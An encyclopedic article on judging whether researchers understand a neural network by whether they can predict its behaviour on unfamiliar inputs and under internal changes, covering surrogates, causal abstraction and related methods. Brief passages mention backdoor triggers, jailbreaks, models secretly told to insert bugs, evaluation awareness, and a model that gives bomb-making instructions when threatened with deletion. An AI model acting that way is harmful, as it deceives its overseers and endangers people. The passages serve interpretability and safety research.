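# Counterfactual and out-of-distribution prediction as the standard for understanding a neural network

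## What can be predicted about a neural network

Counterfactual and out-of-distribution prediction is a proposed standard for judging whether anyone understands a neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots and image recognition. Under this standard, an explanation of a network counts as understanding only if it helps people predict what the network will do in circumstances they have not yet tried. Out-of-distribution inputs differ systematically from the ones researchers used to train or study the network. Counterfactual predictions are about what the network would have done in a given case if one thing had been different, such as a word in the input, a number inside the network or a batch of its training data.

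The standard exists because success at easier predictions is weak evidence of understanding. Someone who knows nothing about how a network works can run it ten thousand times, count the results and predict the next run fairly well. Researchers disagree about how much harder a prediction has to be before success at it shows understanding, and about which simpler methods an explanation has to outperform.

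### Inside a trained network

A neural network turns one list of numbers, such as an encoded photograph or passage of text, into another through a series of layers. Each layer takes the numbers produced by the layer before it, combines them using coefficients that stay the same from one run to the next, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes on the result. The coefficients are the network's weights, or parameters. The numbers passed between layers are its internal states, or activations, which are computed anew for every input. In the notation of *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), the input x is a(0), layer l computes a(l) = f_l(a(l−1)), and the output y is a(L), the state after the last of L layers.

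During training, an automatic procedure repeatedly feeds examples to the network and adjusts its weights towards values that give better outputs. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network on a smaller, chosen set of data. Developers use it to teach a general text predictor to refuse dangerous requests. Programmers never write down the steps by which the finished network will reach its answers.

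A language model outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The same prompt can therefore lead to different answers, so even for a single prompt one can ask how often the model gives a particular answer.

Researchers commonly use two tools to read a network's internal states. A probe is a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from an internal state, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small two-layer network that rewrites an internal state as a short list of active "features", which researchers hope to interpret one by one, and then rebuilds the state from that list, losing some information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues,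 2025), a review of research that tries to reverse-engineer networks, cites a test in which researchers replaced internal states of OpenAI's GPT-4 with an SAE's reconstructions. Even with 16 million features in the SAE, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

### Forecasting by sampling

A distribution of inputs is the source they come from, together with how often it produces each kind. For example, the questions that one company's customers type in a given month form a distribution, and so do the pictures from one camera. A network's familiar, or in-distribution, inputs are those from the source researchers used to train or study it.

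The simplest way to forecast a network's behaviour on familiar inputs is to sample them at random, run the network and count the failures. Suppose a tester does this 3,000 times and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^3000, which is about 5% when p is 0.001. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the network fails on at most about 0.1% of such inputs. This is an example of the rule of three. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) gives the rule as an approximate 95% upper limit of 3/n on an event's rate when the event does not occur in n trials.

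An event of probability p occurs on average once in 1/p runs, so a one-in-a-million failure takes about a million runs to appear once. A tester needs about three million runs without a failure to rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) points out that with far fewer than a million runs, the estimated failure rate will almost certainly be zero. A model that fails once in 10,000 requests has a 74% chance of passing a 3,000-run test without a failure, but it will fail about 100,000 times in a billion requests. *Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) notes that with more than a billion people running AI agents, which act on a user's behalf with little supervision, even a one-in-a-billion failure can happen many times.

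Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, distinguish failures that a test misses because it is too small from those it misses because users' inputs differ from the testers'. They address the first kind, which is arguably easier to deal with, using a method that does not require an account of how the model works. They measure the probability that the model's answer to each test query shows the unwanted behaviour, then extrapolate the trend among the ten highest probabilities to much larger numbers of queries. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time.

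It does require the test queries and the later ones to come from the same source, which Jones and colleagues state as an assumption. The tester's 0.1% bound on the failure rate likewise holds only for inputs like the 3,000. But people devise jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), and a network can keep following a goal it learned in training in settings where that goal no longer fits. Either kind of shift can make catastrophic failures "significantly more common", according to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026).

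### Forecasting with a surrogate

Sampling a network's outputs estimates how often it produces a given kind of output. To predict the output for a particular input without running the network, one can build a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to copy the network's outputs without regard to how the network produces them. The survey of methods in *CX-ToM* (2021) includes surrogates that imitate a network only near one input. LIME, a well-known example, fits a linear formula near that input.

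Researchers sometimes draw conclusions about a network from a surrogate's success. In *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization* (2023), the surrogate learns to reproduce a language network's predictions from only the surface patterns of a text. The paper argues that if the surrogate does this with high fidelity, there is no evidence that the network has learned anything beyond those patterns. This claim is careful because it leaves open the possibility that the network has learned more. But it is easy to go further and conclude that the network relies on these patterns, which can be badly wrong even when the surrogate almost always predicts the network's output correctly.

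### Four questions about one network

The reason is that "what will the network do?" covers four different questions:

- What will it do on more inputs from the familiar source?
- What will it do on unfamiliar inputs?
- What will it do if someone changes its internals?
- What would it do if its developers had trained it differently?

Suppose a fruit grower trains a network to sort photographs of berries into ripe and unripe. The ripe berries are red and the unripe ones green. Most of the ripe berries are also large, and most of the unripe ones are small. Colour and size indicate the same label in 98% of the training photographs, and colour is correct in the other 2%. The network learns to use only colour, but a researcher who does not know this builds a surrogate that uses only size.

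On more photographs from the same farm, the surrogate matches the network 98% of the time. Few people would expect more from such a simple model, and the remaining 2% looks like ordinary noise. The network's internal states hold plenty of information that has no effect on the output, so a probe could well read berry size from them with high accuracy, which might seem to confirm the surrogate. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a probe detects a correlation and can succeed on internal states that have no causal connection to the output.

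The grower then buys a second farm, where a different variety grows large while still green and shrinks as it reddens, so the two cues conflict in every photograph. The network still sorts correctly by colour, but the surrogate, which predicted the network's answers with 98% accuracy the week before, is now wrong every time.

Back at the first farm, the researcher tries an ablation, which means removing or neutralising a component of the network. She replaces the internal states that encode colour with their average over many photographs. Without colour information, the network gives the same answer for every berry. The surrogate contains nothing that corresponds to colour, so it can only predict that the ablation will make no difference. If half the berries are large, its predictions now match the network's answers half the time.

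Finally, the grower retrains the network from scratch on black-and-white photographs. The new network learns to use size, the only cue left, so it differs from the old network on 2% of the photographs from the first farm and on all of those from the second. If the old network had used size, as the surrogate does, removing colour would have made little difference. As an account of the old network, the surrogate therefore gave the wrong forecast of what the change in training would do, even though its outputs match the new network's perfectly, better than they ever matched the old one's.

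More photographs from the first farm would have made the 98% figure more precise, but they would not have helped much in telling the two accounts apart. If the cues had agreed in every photograph, no number of photographs from that farm could have distinguished the accounts.

Real networks show the same pattern. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) trained small language models on strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and nesting up to ten deep, and tested whether the models could supply the right closing bracket. It then simplified the models' internals in different ways. One simplification compressed the internal states that govern attention, which is how a network draws on earlier parts of its input, to as few as four dimensions. On bracket patterns from the training set, the simplified model made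 the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time. On patterns absent from training, the original still got almost everything right, but the simplified model's predictions differed from it considerably. Another simplification made the model attend to exactly one earlier bracket at a time, and this version did slightly better than the original on strings nested more deeply than any in training. So a close match on familiar inputs didn't show even whether a simplified model would underestimate or overestimate the original's accuracy on new ones. These simplified models were also built from the network's own internals, which ought to give them an advantage over a model that copies only its outputs.

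How good a stand-in is therefore depends on the questions it is used to answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) defines an explanation of any kind as a surrogate in a wider sense, a simpler description meant to answer a chosen set of causal questions about a network. Whoever offers the explanation must specify the questions, the kinds of explanation allowed and the measure of error. By that definition, the size rule is a good answer to a narrow set of questions, and the mistake was relying on it for others.

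### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged questions about cause and effect on three levels, often called the rungs of a ladder. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) labels them seeing, doing and imagining. An example of a question at the lowest level, seeing, is what a symptom tells me about a disease. At the second level, doing, I might ask whether my headache will go if I take aspirin. Questions at the top level, imagining, are about how something that has already happened would otherwise have gone, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache.

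Information from a lower rung is not generally enough to answer a question on a higher one. A shop's records of sales at past prices are not enough to predict what would happen if the owner doubled the price tomorrow, because past price rises had other causes and customers may react differently to this one. Similarly, a controlled experiment on a drug does not reveal how a particular patient who took it would have fared without it, because nobody can go back and withhold the dose.

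Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to a language model that refuses some requests. At the level of seeing, a researcher finds that certain internal states in one layer correlate with refusal. This supports the claim that refusal can be predicted from that layer, but no claim about what the layer does. At the level of doing, the researcher replaces those states with others and measures how the refusal rate changes over a set of prompts. At the level of imagining, the researcher takes a single prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded and asks what change to the internal states would have made the model refuse.

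Counterfactual claims are easier to test on networks than on patients, because a researcher can run the same input twice and alter one internal state the second time. This turns many questions about what would have happened into ordinary experiments. Claims about changes that nobody has made are still difficult to test, and Joshi and colleagues hold that they remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

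The four questions about the berry network fit the ladder only loosely. Predicting its outputs on more inputs of a familiar kind belongs to the rung of seeing. Ablation and retraining both belong to doing, since ablation changes the finished network and retraining changes the process that produced it. Unfamiliar inputs have no rung of their own, though Pearl argues that coping with a changed environment requires a causal model of it, not just associations.

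### Why safety researchers care

Safety researchers cannot sample beforehand from most of the situations that worry them. Sharkey and colleagues argue that a finite set of behavioural tests cannot fully capture how a model behaves, since some behaviour may appear only in circumstances no tester foresaw. The clearest case is a backdoor, where someone tampers with a model's training so that it behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in the input. Testers who do not know the trigger can run the model indefinitely without meeting it, but knowledge of the mechanism could in principle expose the backdoor. The most ambitious hope Sharkey and colleagues describe is to identify every component of a network and establish that none would cause a given kind of harm, which would support a prediction about all inputs at once. They say that a strong version of this needs substantial progress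 on current methods.

The review identifies a second kind of prediction that safety work needs, about what a model will become able to do through further training. It cites evidence that fine-tuning mostly makes shallow changes to what a network has already learned. If so, a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests may still be able to fulfill them, and a little more fine-tuning may make it do so. Tests of the current model would not show this.

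Forecasting behaviour in new scenarios without understanding a model's internals is, in their words, "difficult (arguably impossible)", and they define understanding to match: it is the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals with it. Not everyone accepts that definition. Five views of what an explanation must predict, and what it must beat, divide the field:

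- Predicting behaviour is enough, and people understand a network to the extent that they can tell what it will output, by whatever route they get there.
- Understanding means predicting the effects of internal changes, so an explanation has to name parts of the network and be right about what happens when someone alters them.
- Evidence must rule out rival explanations, which is a stiff demand given the theorem of Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, that data from one rung almost never settle the questions on the next.
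- An explanation should estimate behaviour better than sampling does, by reasoning from the network's structure in the way that Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, propose for mathematical quantities that are hard to compute or prove.
- An explanation must beat simple baselines, meaning that it has to improve on the predictions people could already make with cheaper tools.

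## The view that predicting behaviour is enough

The least demanding of the five views holds that predicting a network's behaviour is enough for understanding it, because a network affects the world only through its outputs. A hiring model does harm by rejecting a good candidate, and a chatbot does harm by explaining how to make a weapon. Someone who could forecast every output would know about all such cases in advance. On this view, an account of the internals is one forecasting tool among several, and it adds to understanding only if it improves the forecast score.

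People already treat many machines this way. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that a system needs no explanation if its mistakes have no serious consequences, or if engineers have tested it so well in real use that they trust it. Their examples include postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. People need an explanation when they cannot state the problem completely, as in a complex task where nobody can list every scenario in which the system may fail. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish this from uncertainty that engineers can quantify, such as the error in an estimate of a missile's position. So even on their account, accurate predictions are enough only when the test conditions resemble the conditions of use.

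### Simulatability

A network is simulatable if a person can predict its outputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed two tests of whether an explanation helps people do this. In forward simulation, people receive an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not it is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they receive an explanation, an input and the model's output, and must say what would have to change for the output to be different.

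An explanation can pass the forward test by revealing the answer. LIME's linear formula, for example, includes a predicted probability for the output, so anyone shown the LIME explanation of a test input can read the answer from it. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed their tests to prevent this. They recruited 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and used networks that classified film reviews as positive or negative and people as earning more or less than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, each student studied 16 examples with the network's outputs and then predicted its outputs on new inputs. The student then saw explanations for the 16 examples, but not for the new inputs, and made the predictions again. Hase and Bansal also balanced the inputs by whether the network was right, so that students could not do well just by working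 out the true answer. Their counterfactual test was simpler than the original proposal, since students only had to predict the output for an edited version of an input they had already seen.

Before seeing explanations, students predicted 63% of outputs correctly on the reviews and 71% on the income records. LIME raised accuracy on the income records by 11 percentage points. A method that explains an output with a similar stored example raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.5 points. None of the other three methods clearly helped. The two improvements are slightly uncertain, because Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons, and about one in 20 would pass their threshold by chance if explanations were useless.

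The students also rated the explanations, and their ratings did not predict how much the explanations helped them. People evidently can't tell by introspection whether an explanation has taught them anything, which is a good argument for testing prediction. Hase and Bansal value simulatability as a sign that a person understands why a model produces its outputs. On the view that predicting behaviour is enough, simulatability need not be a sign of anything further, and LIME's success on the income records is as good as any other, even though LIME is a surrogate and contains no information about the network's internals. Researchers now make the same comparison, with and without an explanation, for language models, as in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026).

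### Instrumentalism and the priority of behaviour

The philosophical position behind this view is instrumentalism, which holds that a theory is a tool for predicting observations and can be a good one whether or not the unseen things it mentions exist. An instrumentalist astronomer can forecast the positions of planets using circles that turn on other circles, without believing that those circles exist. Similarly, an instrumentalist can say that a chatbot "wants" to please its users if this helps to forecast its replies, and leave open whether anything inside the network corresponds to wanting.

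The philosophers Friedman and Duede (2026) come close to this view in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. They criticise attempts to find beliefs, desires and intentions inside language models. These attempts belong to a programme that Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, calls propositional interpretability. Researchers in this programme typically list the features of a belief (it is usually true, fits with other beliefs, turns up across many subjects and guides behaviour), then use probes to look for an internal state that has them.

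Friedman and Duede object that this method cannot rule out close alternatives. Someone may accept a claim for practical purposes without believing it, as when a traveller packs for rain because getting wet would be a disaster. Varying the stakes can distinguish the two, because only acceptance changes with them. A probe that separates true sentences from false ones would succeed in either case. Their example about intention is a model writing a rhyming couplet, in which a rhyme it did not use still affected how it wrote the line. One philosopher took this as evidence that the model lacks the commitment that intentions involve. Friedman and Duede reply that people with firm intentions also keep a backup plan and let it shape how they carry out their main plan.

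They draw a parallel with neuroscience, where Krakauer and colleagues argued in 2017 that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation. Krakauer and colleagues also describe a weakly electric fish that adjusts its electric field when it meets another fish. Researchers had studied its responses using signals that covered the whole fish. When they watched the fish hunt, they realised that prey produce much narrower signals, so they tried those and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

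I would not read the fish as a case for instrumentalism, though, and a stricter instrumentalist might wish they had picked another animal.

 

The researchers learned where to look by watching the hunt, but watching alone would not have revealed the mechanism they found. Friedman and Duede accept this and keep a role for tools that read internals. Their argument supports the weaker claim that behavioural evidence is necessary, not the claim that it is enough. They also ask for much broader behavioural evidence than a count of outputs on familiar inputs. They want researchers to vary a model's training and standing instructions, the kinds of prompt it receives, the tools it can use and the conversation so far.

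### Predicting errors from follow-up questions

The view that predicting behaviour is enough would be stronger if a model's outputs were also the best evidence for predicting its behaviour. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, tested this by trying to predict whether a language model's answer to a question is correct. After the model answered, they asked it about 50 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?", and recorded the probability it gave to "yes" for each. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts correctness from these probabilities and a few measures of the model's confidence.

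For comparison, they fitted a linear formula to the model's internal state at the last token. The table gives the AUROC of both predictors for Llama 3 70B, whose internals are public. AUROC is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1.0.

| Questions put to the model | Follow-up questions | Internal state |
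|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (open factual questions) | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| SQuAD (open questions about a passage) | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| HaluEval (detecting made-up content) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| WinoGrande (filling a blank in a sentence) | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| DHate (detecting hate speech) | 0.79 | 1.00 |

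The follow-up questions predict clearly better than the internal method on open questions, but clearly worse on hate speech. They also did better on a new dataset. When Sam and colleagues fitted both predictors on SQuAD and tested them on Natural Questions, the follow-up method scored 0.90 and the internal one 0.49, which is no better than guessing. In a separate experiment, the follow-up method detected with at least 99% accuracy whether someone had secretly instructed a GPT model to put bugs in its code.

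These results show that access to internals does not guarantee a better forecast. They don't show that internals hold less information, because the comparison used one simple formula on one internal state, while the follow-up method ran the model about 50 more times. The method also doesn't depend on the model giving a sensible account of itself. When Sam and colleagues replaced the questions with unrelated text, the responses still helped to predict correctness, though generally less well. They say they treat the responses purely as inputs to a predictor and not as "explanations or understanding of model behavior". Their predictor needs to see the answer first and forecasts only whether it is right, which weakens the objection an instrumentalist could make that they are being too modest.

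### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that black-box forecasts often hold on unfamiliar inputs, which addresses a more serious worry about them. They trained many image models on one source of pictures, measured each model's accuracy on that source and on a different one, and plotted the two figures against each other. Across more than 3,000 models and several changes of source, the points often fell almost exactly on a line. The line accounted for 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and tested on a later recreation of it, and for 98.4% when the change was to satellite images from later years. Old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as modern networks, and training a model for longer or on more pictures from the same source moved it along the line.

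The line is straight only after a change of scale. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Miller and colleagues plot Φ⁻¹(accuracy), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. They also give a simple model in which the line can be derived. Each input is a list of d numbers, and the two classes form round clouds centred at μ and −μ with spread σ. A linear classifier whose weights form a vector θ of length 1 then has accuracy Φ(θ·μ/σ). Suppose the new source has its centres at plus and minus αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and its spread is γσ. Substituting these into the formula gives

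Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + β(θ·Δ)/(γσ).

With many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand, so θ·Δ and the last term are close to zero. Every classifier then falls on a line of slope α/γ. If the slope is 0.7, a classifier with 95% accuracy on the old source gets about 88% on the new one, and one with 99% gets about 95%. We can make this forecast without knowing how a particular classifier works.

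Later work extended the finding. *CNS-Bench* (2025) reports that larger image models in one family hold up better under changes such as altered weather or style only because they are more accurate on familiar images. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that the rate at which pairs of networks agree also follows a line, which researchers can draw without knowing the right answers for the new inputs. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) reports a looser pattern for language models, in which performance falls more the further users' prompts drift from those represented in training.

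### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues also found cases where accuracy on familiar data did not reliably predict accuracy on new data. In one, models had to detect tumours in images of breast tissue from several hospitals. Models with 95% accuracy on images from the familiar hospitals had between 50%, which is equivalent to guessing, and 95% on images from a new hospital, where staff stained and photographed the tissue differently. Like the networks that sort berries by colour or by size, these models performed equally well on familiar data but differently on new data.

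Models that do better on familiar inputs can even do worse on unfamiliar ones. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found this on real data in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. On such data, choosing a model by its accuracy on familiar inputs would miss the best model for unfamiliar inputs. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that mislabelled data together with irrelevant input features can be enough to cause this. Correlations between tests also depend on which models are compared. In *BenchScope* (2026), scores on six language-model benchmarks all correlate positively across 4,576 models, but within a smaller curated group, the correlation between a mathematics test and a test of reasoning about stories is −0.635.

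The line has a further exception that matters for safety, because its derivation assumes that the direction of the shift is unrelated to the classifier. Someone who knows the classifier can align Δ with θ, and the last term is then no longer small. People who write jailbreaks do something similar when they search for inputs on which a particular model fails. A line fitted to accidental changes, such as a new camera or a new year, therefore gives little reason to trust its predictions under deliberate changes.

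A forecaster therefore needs to know which kind of change is coming. Results from the new hospital would show this, but by then the inputs have already been tried. Without those results, the forecaster needs some reason to think that the model relies on features that will stay the same, and accuracy on familiar inputs does not provide one.

### Models that agree on answers but not on evidence

Even a perfect line predicts only average accuracy. To predict individual answers, one might use a second model as a surrogate. Researchers who cannot see inside a commercial model often study an open one in the hope that their findings carry over. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured how well surrogates work for eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Their main test used 3,270 true-or-false questions, each about a short passage.

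For each question, they computed a model's log-odds, ℓ = log P(true) − log P(false), which combines its answer and its confidence in a single number. They then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded the change in ℓ to measure how much the model's answer depended on that sentence. For each pair of models, they calculated how much of the variation in one model's numbers the other's could account for (r²). For the typical pair, this was 0.718 for the log-odds but only 0.451 for the effects of deleting sentences. For the effects of deleting single words, it was 0.168.

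Part of the gap between the models' agreement on answers and their agreement on evidence comes from pooling questions whose answer is "true" with those whose answer is "false". Two models that usually get the answer right will both have high log-odds when the statement is true and low log-odds when it is false, which produces a strong correlation even if their confidence otherwise has little in common. The figures for answers and evidence were 0.498 and 0.428 among the "true" questions, and 0.407 and 0.429 among the "false" ones. When Chlenski and colleagues kept only questions that both models got right, the order reversed, and the models agreed more about which sentences mattered than about how confident to be. The finding that neither kind of agreement reliably indicates the other is therefore more important than the finding that agreement on answers is higher.

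A surrogate's accuracy also varies from question to question. Qwen 2.5 14B was the best open surrogate for GPT-4o. On the third of questions where one sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, it identified the sentence that mattered most to GPT-4o 82% of the time, against 63% for a simple count of shared words. On the other questions it did so only 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help distinguish the two groups of questions.

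None of this required access to GPT-4o's internals. Deleting a sentence and looking at the new answer is a behavioural experiment, so a defender of the view can fairly say that the surrogate failed to predict behaviour on edited inputs. But this defence gives up the weaker version of the view, on which matching a model's outputs on familiar inputs is enough. The defender must now claim that understanding is the ability to predict outputs on any input. This standard is far more demanding, and the view does not explain how anyone could meet it for inputs they have not tried.

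Internal states can also hold information that does not show in the outputs. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) tested whether models distinguish tests from ordinary use. In a small Llama model, a probe told the two apart with an AUROC of 0.873, while the model's own answers were right 50.8% of the time, close to chance. The comparison is rough because the model gave a usable answer on only 60% of items. An instrumentalist can say that information with no effect on outputs is not worth understanding, but this information may affect the output on some prompt that nobody has tried, as a backdoor can.

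The view is weakest when a network needs to be repaired. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on networks' internals, gives the example of a tester who finds that a model will provide bomb-making instructions if the user threatens to delete it. The test shows that the safeguard fails, but not why or which components are responsible. A developer who wants to fix it has to predict what a change to the network will do, and even perfect predictions of the unchanged network's outputs are not enough for that.

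## The view that understanding means predicting the effects of internal changes

On this view, an explanation of a network must correctly predict the effects of changing the network's parts. Someone repairing the network would need these predictions, but the test applies even if no one plans a repair. Two networks that give the same output on every input may need different explanations, because changing their parts may have different effects.

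The view draws on the philosopher James Woodward, who argued in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that an explanation should let people answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause one, so the reading does not explain the storm. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner state the underlying idea of causation: X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of its values, while everything else stays fixed. A probe's success does not establish causation in this sense, because probing involves no intervention.

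Woodward's account might seem to make understanding a network too easy, because researchers have all the weights and can compute the result of any change by running the altered network. In one sense, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction*, researchers already know all the low-level causal facts. They still lack an account that a person can follow and that picks out the differences that matter. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. Saying that the bird pecked because the target was crimson would be misleading, since it suggests that the bird would have ignored a scarlet one. A list of weights is accurate, but it doesn't help a person draw distinctions of this kind.

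### Causal abstraction

A simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changes to the algorithm's variables have the same effects as the matching changes to the network's internal states. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, proposed a way to test this, which has four steps:

1. Propose an algorithm that could produce the network's outputs.
2. Choose a location in the network for each of the algorithm's intermediate variables.
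3. Run the network on one input (the base), but replace the state at one location with the state it has when the network processes another input (the source). This is an interchange intervention, or activation patching.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the two outputs.

Suppose a network takes three digits, x, y and z, and always outputs their sum. Two researchers disagree about what one internal location holds. One thinks it holds x + y and the network adds z afterwards, while the other thinks it holds y + z and the network adds x afterwards. Both algorithms give the right total for every input, so testing the network's ordinary outputs cannot settle the disagreement.

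The researchers run the network on the base (1, 2, 3) and patch in the location's state from the source (4, 5, 7). If the location holds x + y, its state now stands for 4 + 5 = 9, and the network adds the base's z, 3, to output 12. If the location holds y + z, its state now stands for 5 + 7 = 12, and the network adds the base's x, 1, to output 13. If the output stays at 6, the location had no influence on this sum, even if a probe can read x + y from it perfectly.

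One swap is not always enough. Geiger and colleagues illustrated the first hypothesis with the source (4, 5, 6), which gives 12 on both (9 + 3 and 11 + 1). In general, the two predictions are x′ + y′ + z and x + y′ + z′, where the primes mark the source, and they coincide whenever x and z change by the same amount. Researchers therefore make many swaps and compute the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output:

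IIA = (number of swaps with matching outputs) / (number of swaps).

If the location holds x + y, the first hypothesis has an IIA of 100%. The second has an IIA of about 7% on random digits from 0 to 9, although it describes the network's ordinary behaviour just as well. When the base and the source are the same input, a swap changes nothing, so IIA is just the rate at which the algorithm matches the network's ordinary outputs.

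Trained networks are less tidy than this. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, until it could add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. They tested hypotheses like these at every layer. Up to layer 4, the model kept the three numbers separate, and by layer 11 only the total was left. In between, no partial sum was more than partly accurate, though x + y fitted better than y + z, probably because the model processes text from left to right and can use x, but not z, when it reaches y.

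Pîslar and colleagues conclude that these layers hold different quantities for different inputs. They suggest explanations that use different algorithms for different inputs and leave some inputs unexplained. Researchers can make such an explanation more accurate by having it cover fewer inputs, so they have to trade accuracy against coverage. An explanation with no internal variables is always accurate, but it doesn't explain how the network computes its output. An IIA score therefore means little unless researchers also state how much they claimed to explain.

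### Distributed alignment search

The second step, choosing a location, is harder than it looks, because a network can spread one variable over many neurons (the individual numbers in its internal state) and use each neuron for several variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how this can mislead, using a tiny network that computes "p and q". Its inputs are 1 for true and 0 for false, and its two internal neurons are, in round figures,

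h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q.

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8, which gives the right answer for all four inputs.

Each neuron mixes the two variables, because the pair (h₁, h₂) is the pair (p, q) rotated by 20 degrees. A researcher who assumes that h₁ holds p and h₂ holds q will therefore mispredict the effect of some swaps. If the researcher takes a base with p false and q true, and patches in h₁ from a source where both are true, the algorithm now has two true inputs and gives "true". In the network, h₁ becomes 0.60 and h₂ stays at 0.94, so they add up to 1.54 and the output is "false". If the researcher instead undoes the rotation, swaps the first coordinate and reapplies the rotation, the network outputs "true", and all the other swaps work too.

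Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such a rotation automatically. It makes many swaps and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent, the procedure that also trains networks, so that the outputs match the algorithm's as closely as possible. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, who use variables found in this way to forecast a model's errors on unfamiliar inputs, write the patched state as

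r = (I − QᵀQ) r_base + QᵀQ r_source.

The rows of Q are the directions that carry the variable, and I is the identity matrix. The first term keeps everything except the variable from the base, and the second adds the variable from the source.

Geiger and colleagues trained a network to decide whether two pairs of objects were alike, meaning that both contained equal objects or both contained unequal ones. DAS found locations for the variables "the first pair is equal" and "the second pair is equal" with an IIA of 100%. In a language model that judged whether one sentence implied another, it also reached 100% for the variable "one word implies the other", as "dog" implies "mammal". But the state it found there consisted of separate representations of the two words, so the perfect score did not show that the model had worked out the relation between them at that point. Similarly, a location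 in the adding network that held 4 and 5 separately, before they were added, would also give 12.

DAS also needs someone to supply the algorithm first, an approach that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls "what-then-where". More than one algorithm may fit the same network.

### Causal scrubbing

An explanation usually makes claims about many parts of a network. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) proposes a way to test all these claims together. If an explanation is right, it should be possible to replace many activations inside the network without hurting its performance, and causal scrubbing makes as many of these replacements as possible in the same run.

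Suppose a network reports whether the first or the second of three numbers is greater than 3. According to the explanation, component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, and component C, which processes the third, is irrelevant. While the network processes (5, 6, 7), the researcher can replace A's state with its state for (8, 0, 4), because 8 is also greater than 3. C's state can come from any input. The procedure works backwards from the output. For each state, it randomly picks an input that should produce an equivalent state if the explanation is correct, then does the same for the states that feed into that state. In effect, it tests the explanation's strongest prediction, that average performance will stay the same when all these replacements are made at once.

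Redwood Research takes the replacement values from other inputs because researchers who call a component irrelevant usually mean that it carries no information needed for the task. Setting the component to zero or to its average also tests whether the rest of the network still works when given an unusual value.

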